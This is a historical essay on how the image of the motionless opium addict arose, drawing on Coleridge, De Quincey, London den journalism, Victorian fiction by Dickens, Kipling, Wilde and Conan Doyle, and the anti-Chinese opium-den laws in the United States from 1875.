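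In Coleridge's best-known account of taking opium, his body is still but he is composing a poem. He says in the preface to "Kubla Khan", published in 1816, that he took a painkiller at a lonely farmhouse in 1797 and fell asleep in his chair while reading about Kubla's palace. He slept for about three hours and composed two or three hundred lines without any sense of effort. When he woke, he eagerly began writing them down, but a person on business from the village of Porlock kept him for an hour and he lost the rest. A note on a surviving manuscript identifies the painkiller as two grains of opium. Scholars have long doubted parts of the story.

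Coleridge's letters from 1814, when he was living in Bristol, are closer to "The Pains of Opium". When his old publisher Joseph Cottle urged him to rouse himself, he replied that one might as well tell a man with two paralysed arms to cure them by rubbing them together. In another letter that year he asked for a full account of his "wretchedness, and of its guilty cause" to be published after his death, so that his example might do some good. *The Opium Habit, with Suggestions as to the Remedy*, an American collection of 1868 for people trying to stop, prints this request on its title page.

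Coleridge's paralysis did not stop him from buying laudanum. De Quincey later wrote that Coleridge hired porters and coachmen in Bristol to keep him out of druggists' shops by force, but when he wanted to go in, he ordered the same men to let him pass. De Quincey clearly enjoyed this story and may have embellished it.

Coleridge expected to cheat. In April 1816 he arranged to live at Highgate, north of London, with James Gillman, a surgeon who would control his doses. He warned Gillman that he would never tell him a lie but might well act one where laudanum was concerned, and he wanted the servants to have strict orders. He stayed with the Gillmans until he died in 1834, and his biographers report that during those years he secretly bought extra laudanum from a local chemist named Dunn.

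Coleridge published *Biographia Literaria*, his main work of criticism, in 1817 and gave public lectures, but he was notorious for promising books he never finished. Friends waiting for one of those books could reasonably have thought him inert, while the chemist Dunn knew him as a regular customer. Opium had interfered with some of his activities much more than with others, and it had not stopped him from buying more.

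Coleridge arranged obstacles to his own opium supply and then found ways around them. In getting around them, he somewhat resembles the agent of the guarding view, which keeps acting to protect its reward, but that agent has no reason to want its supply cut off.

### What later readers remembered

In *Dreaming*, written a quarter of a century after the *Confessions*, De Quincey explains that the purpose of the earlier work was to reveal "something of the grandeur which belongs potentially to human dreams". Opium mattered because it had given him so many dreams.

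Much of the surviving evidence about his influence concerns dreams or suffering. *The Psychology of Opium Eating* (1854) describes the opium-eater as a tormented person who has lost sleep, love and the comforts of religion, and who feels the eyes of a fiend always on him. It promises to illustrate this with two "memorable instances", which it treats as typical of all opium-eaters. It then says that people in Constantinople had abused the drug's "exhilarating properties", and cites the traveller Richard Madden. Madden had sat among the customers at the opium market in the 1820s and saw much the same behaviour that had made Tott laugh, but he found it horrible. The men had flushed faces and unnaturally bright eyes, talked incoherently and made frightening gestures.

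*The Opium Habit* printed the *Confessions* with recollections of Coleridge and accounts of people who had given up morphine, which presented De Quincey to its readers as a warning and perhaps as an encouragement. The Broadview Press edition gives more attention to the dreams, printing the *Confessions* with "Kubla Khan" and De Quincey's later essays, including *Suspiria de Profundis*, which is also largely about dreams. Arthur Conan Doyle invented a character who takes up opium after reading De Quincey's descriptions of his dreams and sensations.

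Musset announced on the title page of *L'Anglais mangeur d'opium* that he had "augmented" De Quincey's original as well as translated it, so French readers could meet a rather different book. Anyone tracing De Quincey's influence in France therefore has to check whether he wrote a remembered passage.

Editors and translators choose passages for their own purposes, so their choices are an imperfect guide to what ordinary readers took away. Reviews, diaries and letters would be better evidence. Still, none of these uses of the book gives special prominence to the night at the window, the one passage where an opium-eater neither wants nor does anything.

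If the *Confessions* helped spread the image of the inert addict, the joke about the Turks may have contributed as much as that passage. De Quincey mentioned the "equestrian statues" to argue that opium need not produce torpor, but he never disputed that the Turks sat like that. A reader could easily forget his argument about the timing of doses and remember the men on their logs.

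## London opium dens in journalism and fiction, 1866 to 1891

De Quincey made fun of Turkish opium-eaters he had never seen, but in the 1860s journalists began visiting opium dens in the East End of London and describing the smokers for British readers. The dens were rooms where customers paid to smoke prepared opium, usually lying down. Many customers were Chinese sailors or lascars, the Asian seamen who worked on British ships.

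The journalists mostly visited the dens in the evening and saw men lying on a bed. Several also recorded what these men did for a living, which is harder to reconcile with the idea that addicts do nothing. Novelists and short-story writers used the dens as settings, and in most of their stories at least one of the drowsy figures has a hidden purpose.

### An evening at Yahee's

*Lazarus, Lotus-Eating* appeared on 12 May 1866 in *All the Year Round*, Charles Dickens's weekly magazine. In it, Parkinson sets out to follow a Chinese beggar home to an opium den. The article opens at nine o'clock on a Saturday evening in the City of London, where Parkinson gives a few pence to the beggar, a ragged man he calls Lazarus, and then looks for a policeman who can tell him where Lazarus lives.

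The policeman knows these beggars well. In Parkinson's version of his speech, they "beg, and duff, and dodge about the West-end" by day and spend nothing until night. ("Duffing" was selling shoddy goods as something better.) At night they want opium, and the policeman tells Parkinson he will find half a dozen of them in one bed, smoking and sleeping "like so many dormice". He evidently saw no conflict between their hustling for money all day and lying in bed with opium at night.

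On the way, Parkinson stopped at two police stations to get an escort. He noted that the delay didn't matter, because it was only half past ten and smoking seldom peaked before eleven. He was therefore arriving when he could expect to find the most men lying down.

The den was in Bluegate Fields, a slum near the docks, and its keeper was an old Chinese man named Yahee. He lay coiled on the bed in his shirt and trousers, with his bare feet under him. He welcomed the party without speaking and never raised his head again, turning only to light his pipe at the lamp. Parkinson compared his face to a mummy's and his stillness to "a piece of mechanism". This was Parkinson's fourth visit in nearly three years, and he had found Yahee in a stupor every time.

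Parkinson's informants nevertheless all called Yahee a good manager and a shrewd dealer, among them a police sergeant, an inspector, a local woman named Mrs Abdallah and Lazarus. Yahee had rented the same house for more than twenty years, at three shillings a week. He took in lodgers, cooked every meal, washed the plates and chopsticks, swept both rooms and prepared the opium by a method he refused to share. He smoked with his eyes shut until after midnight, told stories and sang until morning, and then went out to buy fish and rice. Parkinson called this "a trying mode of life" and thought Yahee might well be over eighty.

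Parkinson admits he can't explain how Yahee keeps track of the money, prevents cheating or controls how much the customers smoke. A morning visit might have explained the money. But the customers smoked at night, with Yahee on the bed beside them, so he was probably paying more attention than he seemed to.

Outside the den, some customers swept crossings or worked in tea-shops, and others hawked goods or begged. A young Bengali asleep in the corner was a ship's cook who couldn't find work on a ship. Parkinson's guide blamed his idleness not on opium but on the treatment of men like him on ships, where they earned a pound a month and sometimes only ten shillings. Another smoker, known as Chow Chee John Potter, relied on charity and told Parkinson that he smoked as much as he could get, "sometimes all day and all night", if Christians were good to him.

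### What a night visit leaves out

Parkinson probably made all four of his visits late in the evening. If so, he saw the same few hours of Yahee's day each time, and the visits were not independent evidence of how Yahee lived. Another visit at that hour would not have shown him what Yahee did in the mornings.

Parkinson went on a Saturday, as did at least two of the later reporters, so what they saw may not show how the smokers spent the rest of the week. Many English labourers got drunk on Saturday nights, but few people would have judged a labourer's whole week by an evening in a public house.

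A visitor is also likely to meet the heaviest smokers, because they stay longest. The Daily Telegraph's *A London Opium Den*, which a New Zealand newspaper reprinted in 1881, describes regulars who would "snatch a couple of hasty pipes" if they had business to attend to, and others who stayed for two or three days. If twelve men use a den during a six-hour evening, ten for half an hour each and two for the whole evening, someone who looks in at a random moment will find the two long stayers and, on average, fewer than one of the others (10 × 0.5 ÷ 6 ≈ 0.8). About seven in ten of the men in the room will be long stayers, although they make up only one in six of the evening's customers.

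Visitors to the dens affected what they saw there. While Parkinson was at Yahee's, a Chinese knife-throwing performer came to the door, recognised the police sergeant who had sent him to prison, swore at him and left. Others with reason to avoid the police would presumably also have left, if they were able to get up. Somebody also suggested a stimulant other than opium, and those who could still speak chose gin, so any drowsiness later that night may not have been due to opium alone.

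Accounts of evening visits to opium shops predate the London reports. *Household Words*, the magazine Dickens ran before *All the Year Round*, quoted Lord Jocelyn, the military secretary to a British expedition to China, on the opium shops of Singapore. At nine in the evening, Jocelyn wrote, some customers lay on couches with "an idiot smile", while others laughed and talked wildly after a first pipe. Others were just arriving, half distracted by a craving they had been "obliged to subdue during the day". Jocelyn deplored what he saw, but his account implies that the new arrivals had spent the day elsewhere without opium.

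### Later reporters in the same few rooms

Many readers and writers expected something grander than Yahee's bed. According to The Victorian Web, Henry Morley described an imaginary trip to China in *Household Words* in 1851, in which the travellers recline luxuriously over their pipes and lose most of their consciousness after three whiffs. A writer for *London Society* in 1868, quoted in Elliott's *Illicit Consumption*, half expected to find "eastern grandees" on sofas.

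In *An Opium Smoke in Tiger Bay*, which he included in an 1874 book, Greenwood says he hoped for a keeper dressed as a mandarin, but the keeper was a lame, shabby Chinese man in a sort of stableman's smock. He was out when Greenwood arrived, and his English wife, who was ill, was at home preparing the opium. She shredded it onto a sieve over a saucepan of water, simmered it, and stirred until the liquid at the bottom was like thin treacle. She thought that breathing the fumes was killing her.

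The keeper came back with two Chinese sailors, who leaped eagerly onto the bed. He toasted a pea-sized piece of opium for each of them. They finished their pipes and then "lay still as dead men". Greenwood couldn't bear to look. After ten or twelve minutes the sailors began to revive and got up yawning. They staggered to the fire and smoked tobacco while Greenwood tried the opium, which made him violently sick.

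Greenwood estimated how long the stillness lasted, whereas other descriptions leave the impression that smokers lay like that all night. He expected the two men to smoke perhaps half a dozen more pipes. If each pipe brought another twelve minutes of stillness, they would have been motionless for a little under an hour and a half in all, and would have spent the rest of the evening smoking, recovering and waiting for the next pipe.

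The Daily Telegraph reporter saw much the same cycle in a busier house with an Irish landlord. Customers from distant parts of London came for a quiet pipe in the daytime, but the crowd arrived at dusk, so the reporter came back then and counted thirteen customers. Six were smoking on a mattress, five were sitting on a bench waiting for a place, and two lay by the wall as if asleep or dead. When a smoker passed out, the attendant dragged him off the mattress and the first man on the bench sprang up to replace him. The two by the wall came round shivering, smoked a cigarette each and joined the queue.

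Only two of the thirteen were lying insensible when the reporter came in. The men on the bench were still, but they were waiting, and they had little of the contentment associated with the inert addict. The reporter thought they kept their eyes closed so that nothing would interrupt their thoughts of past and future pipes.

Two reports describe a Chinese keeper in Bluegate Fields called Johnson, probably the same man. Good Words' *Opium-Eating in London*, which another New Zealand newspaper reprinted in 1871, first shows him on his bed, "corpse-complexioned", his face twitching until he gets his pipe alight. He claims he could smoke five hundred dozen pipes a day if he could get them. His lodger, a ship's cook who lives by selling penny packets of scent in the street, laughs at this. On another night Johnson is joking, smoking a cheroot and holding the lamp for his customers. One lascar lies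 motionless, but a sailor sings by the fire and the others burst out laughing.

About four years later, on a Saturday night in 1875, Ritchie found Johnson cheerful and sweating in a tiny, smoke-filled room, as he describes in *Days and Nights in London*. Johnson's customers lay curled on the beds, looking the "picture of happiness and ease", and talked to Ritchie about tea, beer and their wives. They had finished their day's work and come for a few whiffs, a chat, a cup of tea and some bread and butter before returning to sleep on board ship. Ritchie had De Quincey and Coleridge in mind and asked about splendid dreams, but the customers had never heard of such things and told him that opium took away pain.

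Ritchie's companion, a missionary who had worked in the district for about sixteen years, had never seen the smokers intoxicated. His testimony deserves more weight than an impression from a single evening, but it doesn't cover every smoker. The smokers Ritchie met told him that a woman called Lascar Sall smoked five shillings' worth a day, forty times the three-halfpence that each of them said he spent on a smoke.

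In *Good Words*, a den keeper named Eliza says that wanting a pipe and not being able to get one is a hundred times worse than craving drink, like repeated electric shocks or a knife scraping along the bone. The reporter found her reclining with her pipe within reach, but by her account, a heavy smoker like her might not stay quiet for long without opium.

These reporters had few dens to visit. *Good Words* puts the number known to the police at two, down from six or more. Elliott, drawing on the historians Virginia Berridge and Ross Forman, reports an estimate that the journalists were visiting just two dens, although one contemporary observer thought there were perhaps a dozen. London's Chinese district had some five or six hundred residents at a time, mostly sailors between voyages. Several reporters had probably described the same den, but readers who came across the scene in half a dozen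 magazines could easily believe that dens were everywhere.

Londoners got most of their opium from chemists rather than dens, as laudanum or in patent medicines such as chlorodyne, which its makers advertised for ailments from teething pains to diphtheria. Elliott found that even taking too much caused little scandal. The household manual *Mrs Beeton's* advised readers who had done so to drink tea or coffee, or to walk about.

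### Dickens's choirmaster and the woman who follows him

Dickens's last novel, *The Mystery of Edwin Drood*, opens in an opium den at dawn. Dickens edited the magazine that printed Parkinson's article, and according to the Victorian Web, he almost certainly visited one of the two real dens. The novel's den-keeper, like Yahee, boasts of a secret way of preparing the drug.

Charles Dickens's *The Mystery of Edwin Drood* (1870) opens in a London opium den. John Jasper, a cathedral choirmaster, wakes on a broken bed beside a Chinese man, a lascar and the woman who keeps the den. He has smoked five pipes since midnight. The woman offers him another, complains that trade is slack and says opium now costs more than three shillings and sixpence a thimbleful, then sinks back on her face.

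Jasper gets up, bends down to hear what the woman is muttering and pronounces it "Unintelligible!" He seizes the Chinese man by the throat, drags the lascar onto the floor, listens to both and comes to the same verdict with obvious relief. The lascar reaches for his knife, but the woman has taken it from him for safety. Jasper leaves some silver on the table, and by that afternoon he is in his robe at the cathedral, singing at evening service.

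Jasper worries about what people say under opium because he is secretly in love with Rosa, who is engaged to his nephew, Edwin Drood. In *The Dawn Again*, the last chapter Dickens finished, Jasper returns to the den more than six months after Edwin disappears. He tells the woman that he used to lie there imagining a dangerous "journey" with a companion, which he took "hundreds of thousands of times". When he really made the journey, he says, it was over so quickly that it hardly seemed worth doing. Dickens died in 1870 with the novel half written, but most readers have concluded that the journey was Edwin's murder.

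If they are right, the imaginary satisfaction Jasper found in the den did not keep him from acting, and the opium seems to have let him rehearse the act. He says he went there for relief when he couldn't bear his life, and that he always had to get the journey off his mind before the pleasant visions could begin.

The woman questions Jasper while she tends his pipe, nudging him whenever he falls silent, until he lies "a log upon the bed". She then reveals that months earlier, when he stood over her and decided that nobody in the room could give him away, she was listening. Like some of the journalists, Jasper had assumed that a person lying still was unaware of what was happening around them.

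At daylight, Jasper pays and leaves. The woman seems to be settling down to sleep, but she goes after him as soon as the stairs stop creaking. She waits for hours outside his lodgings, living on bread and milk. She once followed him most of the way to Cloisterham, the cathedral town, before losing him. This time she checks at the lodgings that he is going back there, and arrives before him. She learns his name and job from a stranger, whom she also persuades to give her three shillings and sixpence for opium, the same sum Edwin gave her the previous Christmas Eve. Next morning she stands behind a pillar in the cathedral and shakes her fists at Jasper while he sings.

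Dickens doesn't reveal what she wants. She has smoked for years and has a bad cough and shaking hands, yet she spends more than a day tracking a customer across two towns. Jasper keeps his post, his rooms and his reputation. Both lie motionless at some point, but neither has lost interest in the world outside the den.

### Kipling's sixty rupees a month

Only one of the four stories centres on a smoker who is really contented, idle and indifferent. It is Kipling's *The Gate of the Hundred Sorrows*, which is set in Lahore rather than London. Kipling was eighteen when a Lahore newspaper printed it in September 1884, and British readers could find it in *Plain Tales from the Hills* from 1888. According to Radcliffe and McGivering, in a piece also titled *The Gate of the Hundred Sorrows*, the critic Andrew Lang thought the story beat De Quincey "on his own ground".

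The speaker is Gabral Misquitta, a man of mixed European and Asian descent who has six weeks to live. He once earned at least three hundred rupees a month on a timber contract in Calcutta. Now he smokes in a den called the Gate and can no longer do a day's work. People said that his smoking killed his wife, and he used to feel sorry about it but no longer does. He is "quiet and soothed and contented", and nothing matters much to him.

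Misquitta can live like this because an aunt left him sixty rupees a month, which he doesn't have to collect himself. Fung-Tching, the first owner of the Gate, used to draw the money, hand back about half for living expenses and keep the rest in exchange for all the opium Misquitta wanted. Fung-Tching also smoked day and night, but he stayed shrewd about money and died with savings.

The Gate began with ten regular smokers, and the fates of the others show how unusual Misquitta's arrangement is. Two government clerks lost their jobs and could no longer pay. Misquitta explains that nobody who has to work in daylight can smoke like this for long. A woman from the bazaar, who had somehow come into money, died after six months, and Misquitta thinks Fung-Tching took her bangles. An Englishman drank himself to death, and one of the northerners was killed in a fight. By the end five are left, and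 the new owner won't give any of them opium on credit.

A visitor at that point would find a room of quiet people who had given up everything for opium. He wouldn't find the clerks, because smokers who run out of money disappear, and Misquitta doesn't know what happened to them.

This is the closest any of these stories comes to the idle view, and it depends on Misquitta's free supply. That supply gets worse when Fung-Tching's nephew takes over, lets the mats rot and mixes burnt bran into the opium. By now Misquitta needs a dozen pipes to make the dragons on his pillow move, where three used to be enough, so he has good reason to care about quality. On the guarding view, he should do something about it. He thinks of taking a room of his own, but he stays and complains about the bran, because he decides that moving would be too much trouble and that the nephew, who now draws the sixty rupees,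 would probably kill him for leaving.

The story is hard to use as evidence about real smokers. Radcliffe and McGivering note that Kipling may have taken it down from a real speaker or invented it after his night walks in Lahore. It is better evidence of what Kipling, then a careful young reporter, thought a life of torpor would cost and who would have to pay for it.

### Drowsy figures in Wilde and Conan Doyle

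In Oscar Wilde's *The Picture of Dorian Gray* (1891), Dorian goes to the docks to forget a murder. He rides through the rain with "listless eyes", thinking of dens where, in The Literature Page's text of the novel, "one could buy oblivion". But his craving makes him restless and rather efficient. He gets out and hurries the rest of the way on foot, looking over his shoulder in case someone is following. In Shmoop's *The Picture of Dorian Gray Full Text*, he reaches a shabby house between two factories in seven or eight minutes and gives a special knock.

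Inside, Dorian meets Adrian Singleton, a young man he helped to ruin, whose friends no longer speak to him. Singleton is the chapter's inert addict, and says that as long as he has opium he doesn't want friends. SparkNotes' *Summary* points out that Singleton troubles Dorian's conscience and makes it impossible for him to escape himself, so he decides to go to another den on the wharf. He has money, and gives some to a woman to stop her talking to him, but he leaves without smoking.

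As Dorian leaves, the woman calls him "Prince Charming", the name the actress Sibyl Vane used for him before she killed herself. In Storgy's *Chapter XVI*, a drowsy sailor who would have passed for one of the sleepers hears the name, jumps up, chases Dorian into a dark archway and holds him at gunpoint. The sailor is Sibyl's brother James, who has been waiting years for this chance.

The whole plot of Arthur Conan Doyle's *The Man with the Twisted Lip* (December 1891) depends on such mistakes. Dr Watson goes to a den near London Bridge to fetch Isa Whitney, a patient missing for two days. Through the smoke he sees bodies in strange poses on wooden berths, most silent and some muttering. Whitney thinks it is Wednesday, and sobs when Watson tells him it is Friday. He believes he has been there a few hours and smoked three or four pipes. "I can do nothing for myself," he says, so Watson pays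 the bill and puts him in a cab.

Sherlock Holmes sits by the fire in an opium den, disguised as a wrinkled old man, with a pipe hanging between his knees as if he were too weak to hold it. He plucks at Watson's coat, and for a moment his back straightens and his eyes clear. He has come to listen to the smokers' ramblings for clues, as he has done before. He chose the disguise because nobody in a den looks twice at another stupefied old man.

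Holmes is looking for Neville St Clair, a respectable family man whose wife has seen him at an upstairs window of the den. St Clair shows no sign of ever having taken opium. He rents the room to change in. Every morning he paints a scar on his face, puts on a red wig and goes out to beg in the City, and every evening he washes and goes home to Kent. As a reporter on two pounds a week, he first begged for a day to research an article. Later he begged for ten days to pay off a £25 debt, and after that he knew he could earn a week's wages in a day by "sitting still". His coat turns up in the mud of the Thames with 421 pennies and 270 halfpennies in the pockets, a total of £2 6s 4d. He pays the den's lascar manager well to keep his secret.

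In "The Man with the Twisted Lip", Holmes solves the case by sitting cross-legged on a heap of cushions until dawn with an ounce of tobacco, "silent, motionless". De Quincey had also claimed, of his own nights at the window, that a man who looks idle may be thinking hard. Of the story's still figures, only the opium smokers in the berths are as helpless as they look, and one of them, Whitney, has a wife and a doctor to rescue him.

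In these stories, a still figure in an opium den is quite often a spy, an avenger or a shrewd businesswoman. The surprise only works if readers expect such people to be harmless, so the stories by Conan Doyle and Wilde are good evidence that the image of the inert addict was familiar by 1891, though they give little reason to think anyone applied it to every addict.

### What the British feared in the dens

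If there were only a few dens and their customers were mostly tired sailors, we need to explain why people wrote so much about them. According to Elliott's summary, Berridge's *Opium and the People* (1981), the main history of the drug in England, argues that the den reports expressed wider tensions in late Victorian society over race and class. Middle-class Londoners were already worried about the health of the slums and the purity of the population, and descriptions of dark rooms full of foreigners drew on those worries.

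In *Pleasures and Pains* (1995), the literary scholar Barry Milligan connects the dens more closely with empire. Britain had fought two wars with China, in 1839–42 and 1856–60, and forced it to accept the opium trade. Milligan sees in the den stories a fear that Asians were now colonising London in turn. This fear didn't match the trade very well. Elliott notes that the opium sold in Britain came mainly from the Ottoman Empire through British firms, while the Indian crop went to Asia.

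The fear of reversal does help to explain why these accounts keep describing Englishwomen who come to look Chinese. Dickens's den-keeper has smoked herself "into a strange likeness of the Chinaman" beside her. Greenwood thought that his keeper's English wife was acquiring Chinese features, and blamed her marriage. Both descriptions treat being Chinese as something an English person could catch. Polsky argues in *The Novel Ingestion of Opium and Orientalism* that Jasper similarly collapses the barrier between East and West by moving easily between the cathedral and the den. Kipling's Misquitta, however, believes that opium hardly affects Chinese people and ruins everyone else.

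Other historians think the smokers' stillness itself frightened the British. Howard Padwa argues that the British saw economic energy as part of their national character, so a drug that made people sedate and passive threatened it. Joyce Madancy finds a fear that opium made men feminine and useless. Elliott thinks Padwa neglects the women in these reports, whom male journalists described as pale, respectable victims of Chinese men. She also disputes Berridge's emphasis on general anxieties, arguing that buying and smoking opium raised distinct fears.

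Elliott's evidence partly supports Berridge. If sedation had been the main worry, chlorodyne and laudanum should have caused about as much alarm as opium smoking, since far more people took them. But Londoners mostly accepted opium when an English chemist sold it as medicine. They seem to have been more alarmed by who sold the drug and where people took it than by what it did to the body.

Padwa and Madancy may still be right about what journalists chose to emphasise. A writer who feared national idleness had a reason to dwell on the men on the bed and say little about those due back on their ship. But in the same reports, journalists also accused the dens of trickery, gambling, prostitution and violence. Elliott cites a later historian who reads Parkinson's article as showing Yahee enslaving his British customers through his secret method, which a man in a trance could hardly do. Readers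 would have come away picturing both customers who couldn't move and keepers who missed nothing, with Yahee as an example of each.

By the end of the century some reporters found the dens clean, harmless and even friendly, and described them as one stop on a day trip to the Chinese district, along with the restaurants. In 1897 George Duckworth, who was gathering notes for Charles Booth's survey of London, visited an Indian cook turned opium-seller and his English wife. She told him that she couldn't even clean the house without smoking a pipe first. Duckworth talked to them about the best kinds of opium and left when they began to smoke, whereas most of the journalists had mainly described people who were already smoking.

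## The campaign against opium dens in the United States

In November 1875, nine years after Parkinson visited the London dens with a police escort, San Francisco made it a crime to keep or visit an opium den. The city's police were raiding dens that year to arrest the customers. The law was the first in America against a drug other than alcohol, and many cities and states copied it.

The campaign against the dens produced many descriptions of motionless smokers, but the campaigners usually worried more about who was in the dens than about the smokers' stillness.

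### The San Francisco ordinance

Reason's *Anti-Chinese Xenophobia Fueled America's First Drug War* quotes the ordinance, under which "no person" could keep, visit or help support any place "where opium is smoked". Read literally, this included private homes. Offenders faced a fine of $50 to $500 (roughly 3% to 30% of a clerk's annual salary) or ten days to six months in jail. The ordinance did not cover morphine injections or the opium that people swallowed in patent medicines.

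The city's Board of Supervisors acted on a report from its health and police committee. The committee warned that Chinese-run dens were serving "white men and women", including young people "of respectable parentage". It said that customers inhaled the fumes until they reached "a state of stupefaction", and that the habit might become one of the city's main vices. Stupor was therefore among the official reasons for the law. But the committee also complained that young men in "respectable business avocations" visited the dens nightly, which suggests that many of these customers still had jobs.

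The police made their first raid at about two in the morning on 6 December 1875, at 609 Dupont Street. They arrested the two Chinese keepers, whom the *San Francisco Examiner* did not name, and four customers: Fannie Whitmore, Cora Martinez, James Dennison and Charles Anderson. A court convicted all six the same day and gave them the minimum fine.

In Stanford Law School's *The Drug War at 100* (2014), the legal scholar George Fisher argues that the supervisors were trying to protect white people, especially the young. The police often ignored dens that served only Chinese customers. Their chief, Phillip Crowley, said all they could do was stop the Chinese from opening places "where whites might resort to smoke". An 1887 Idaho law punished only white den-keepers and white smokers.

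Most historians put more weight on hostility to the Chinese. White (2014), in *Race and Class in Early Anti-drug Legislation in the United States*, cites John Helmer and Thomas Vietorisz, who thought the campaign was meant to get rid of the Chinese and gave police an excuse to search their premises. Jim Baumohl, who studied the ordinance in detail, saw it as part of a pattern of legal harassment, aimed at preventing sex between Chinese and white people.

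Fisher has good evidence about whom the police arrested, but his account doesn't fully explain why the supervisors singled out smoking. White families also took opium in medicines, and the ordinance did nothing to protect them. The supervisors could easily have both wanted to protect white customers and found smoking especially alarming because the Chinese did it.

### How the laws spread

Virginia City, a mining town in Nevada, passed a similar ordinance in 1876. Nevada followed with a state law in 1877 and California in 1881. Brecher (1972), in *The Consumers Union Report on Licit and Illicit Drugs*, counts twenty-seven state and city laws against opium smoking by 1914.

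Some judges were uneasy about these laws. In 1886, the federal judge Matthew Deady upheld a Chinese man's conviction under an Oregon law against selling opium for non-medical use, but remarked that "smoking opium is not our vice" and that the legislators may have wanted mainly to annoy the Chinese. He held that their motives could not affect the law's validity. The next year, California's Supreme Court blocked a Stockton ordinance that made it a crime for two or more people to meet to smoke opium. Justice Jackson Temple wrote that the police power existed to protect people's rights, "not to banish sin from the world".

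The laws did more to change where people smoked opium than to stop them from smoking it. H. H. Kane, a physician whom Brecher quotes, reported that San Francisco's larger dens closed but the small ones in Chinatown stayed busy. Congress raised the import duty on smoking opium from $6 to $10 a pound in 1883 and to $12 in 1890, then cut it to $6 in 1897 because the higher rates had encouraged smuggling. Brecher calculates that the amount smoked each year rose sevenfold over more than thirty years of such efforts, even without counting smuggled opium.

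Boston may have been an exception. According to Points' *Of Ragamuffins and Dens*, the city's health commissioner expected to find dens full of Chinese smokers, but one of the largest held a single Chinese smoker and a crowd of well-dressed white people. After Massachusetts passed a law in 1885, respectable customers largely disappeared from reports of raids. Some smokers avoided the dens but still used opium. In 1888, for example, four Harvard students who feared a raid persuaded a dealer to bring opium to the university. One of them, Frank Mills, falsely claimed to be an experienced smoker, kept asking for more pipes, and died.

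### Tireless workers and idle smokers

The Chinese population of the United States grew from about 35,000 in 1860 to more than 100,000 in 1880. Most lived in California, where they made up 9% of the population and perhaps a quarter of the workforce. The transcontinental railway was finished in 1869, the mines were yielding less, and a long depression began in the 1870s. White workers complained that the Chinese worked too hard for too little money. The Workingmen's Party of California, founded in 1877, adopted the slogan "The Chinese must go!"

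This complaint is hard to reconcile with the image of the inert addict. White reports that some campaigners resolved the conflict by claiming that opium let the Chinese work longer and harder, which gave them an unfair advantage. Labour agitators also blamed opium for Chinese workers' willingness to accept low wages and terrible conditions. Earlier, labour contractors had offered Chinese workers a monthly allowance of opium to attract them to California, so they presumably didn't expect the drug to stop the men from working.

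Other critics made both accusations at once. In April 1876, the *San Francisco Chronicle* filled its front page with an article that described the Chinese as prone to opium smoking and other vices, but also as an industrious "human tidal wave" that threatened American miners, mechanics and tradesmen. The writer admitted that the movement against them was partly about money and advised campaigners to stress its "moral and social aspect", which opium made easier.

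The Chinese Exclusion Act of 1882 barred Chinese labourers from entering the country for ten years. In 1887 Congress forbade Chinese people to import opium, and a few years later it allowed only American citizens to manufacture opium for smoking. These rules make more sense as measures against Chinese business than as measures against torpor, since opium prepared by a citizen was just as likely to put the smoker to sleep.

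### What the campaigners feared

Some reformers did object to idleness. Drawing on the historian David Musto, Garner writes in *Chinese Opium Dens and the "Satellite Fiends of the Joints"* that temperance campaigners associated opium smoking with indolence and passivity, in a country that prized hard work. The journalist Jacob Riis came close to describing a fully inert addict in 1890, when he wrote that young white women in New York's Chinatown worshipped "nothing save the pipe". Their calm disturbed him, because he thought they knew how far they had fallen and were less concerned about it than anyone else.

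The stillness of opium smokers could also count in the drug's favour. The *Chronicle* article of 1876 called opium smoking a new and "perhaps an improved" form of drunkenness because it did not make people fight or destroy things. A reader who worried mainly about public order might have preferred the opium den to the saloon.

Campaigners talked more often about the seduction of white women. Kane, whom Fisher quotes, wrote that male smokers persuaded women and girls to try the pipe and then "effected their ruin". Kane said these men were Americans, but others blamed the Chinese. In 1883, Irish members of a Catholic young men's association in New York accused their Chinese neighbours of luring girls of eleven and twelve into dens. The *New York Times* called the story preposterous. It was exposed as a hoax in little over a week, but newspapers across the country had already repeated it.

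In the stories of seduction, opium makes the woman helpless, while the man who smokes beside her stays alert enough to take advantage of her. Her torpor is part of the danger only because he can still plan and act.

The fear of racial mixing overlapped with this one, although it didn't require a seducer. In 1876, the San Francisco police officer James Rogers reported finding white women and Chinese men "side by side under the effects of this drug", which he called a humiliating sight. Fisher argues that such reports became common only in 1883 and so can't explain the first laws. Rogers's report doesn't disprove Fisher's argument, because he wrote it after the ordinance had passed, but it shows that the worry existed in San Francisco well before the New York hoax.

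Campaigners also associated the dens with crime. The historian David Courtwright, whose work Points summarises, found that opium smoking spread from Chinese immigrants to a white "underworld" of gamblers, prostitutes and petty criminals. The New Republic's *Map of San Francisco's Chinatown in 1880s Shows Brothels, Opium Dens* describes how the city mapped its dens alongside its brothels and gambling rooms. Campaigners mostly feared the company that smokers kept. A smoker asleep in a den posed little threat to property, but might steal during the day.

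Fisher's later work gives stupor a larger role. Stanford Law School's *Rethinking the War on Drugs* summarises his 2024 book, *Beware Euphoria*, which traces American drug laws to an old moral objection to "pleasures that numb the mind". If he is right, the committee's remark about stupefaction should be taken seriously. But the objection is to giving up the ability to reason, even for an hour, for the sake of pleasure. It applies even to a smoker who goes to work the next morning, so people could hold it without believing that addicts spent their lives idle.

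### Company in the dens

Kane published *Opium-smoking in America and China* in 1882, after experimenting on himself and watching other smokers. According to The Spectator's review of the book, he found that opium at first gave "a happiness and a freedom from care" that nothing else could. Some men seemed to smoke without noticeable injury, but he thought the habit harmful to the average person and possibly ruinous. His verdict was more moderate than that of most campaigners, and it allows for smokers who carried on with ordinary life.

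Opium smoking spread from friend to friend. *Opium-smoking in America and China* reports that the first white smoker in America was said to be a "sporting character" named Clendenyn, who persuaded the second to try it in 1871. An actress who smoked in San Francisco similarly said that someone would suggest a trip to Chinatown, and the opium-house would gain another customer. She preferred opium to whiskey and had no regrets.

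Smokers also had a sense of belonging to a group. White repeats a story from the sociologist Alfred Lindesmith about a smoker who found someone injecting drugs in the bathroom of a den. He told the other smokers there was a "dope fiend" in the bathroom and asked them to help throw the person out. He evidently didn't consider himself a dope fiend, and he expected the others to get up from their bunks and help.

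Smokers reported different effects. In October 1876, a reporter for the *Yerington Times* paid fifty cents to smoke in a basement under a Chinese laundry in Nevada. Clairitage's *Opium Dens in Nevada* (2021) says that five pipes left him feeling "somewhat glorious" and ready for a nap. Points' *Taking Opium in 1861* notes that of the other reporters who tried opium, some described seeing God and paradise, while others thought the drug was good for little except sleep. These were mostly beginners, so regular smokers may have reacted differently.

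### Opium at home

Many more Americans took opium without visiting a den. In *The Opium Habit*, the 1868 collection that reprinted De Quincey, Day estimated that the United States had 80,000 to 100,000 confirmed opium-eaters, based partly on what druggists told him. According to Kane, the first white American took up opium smoking that same year.

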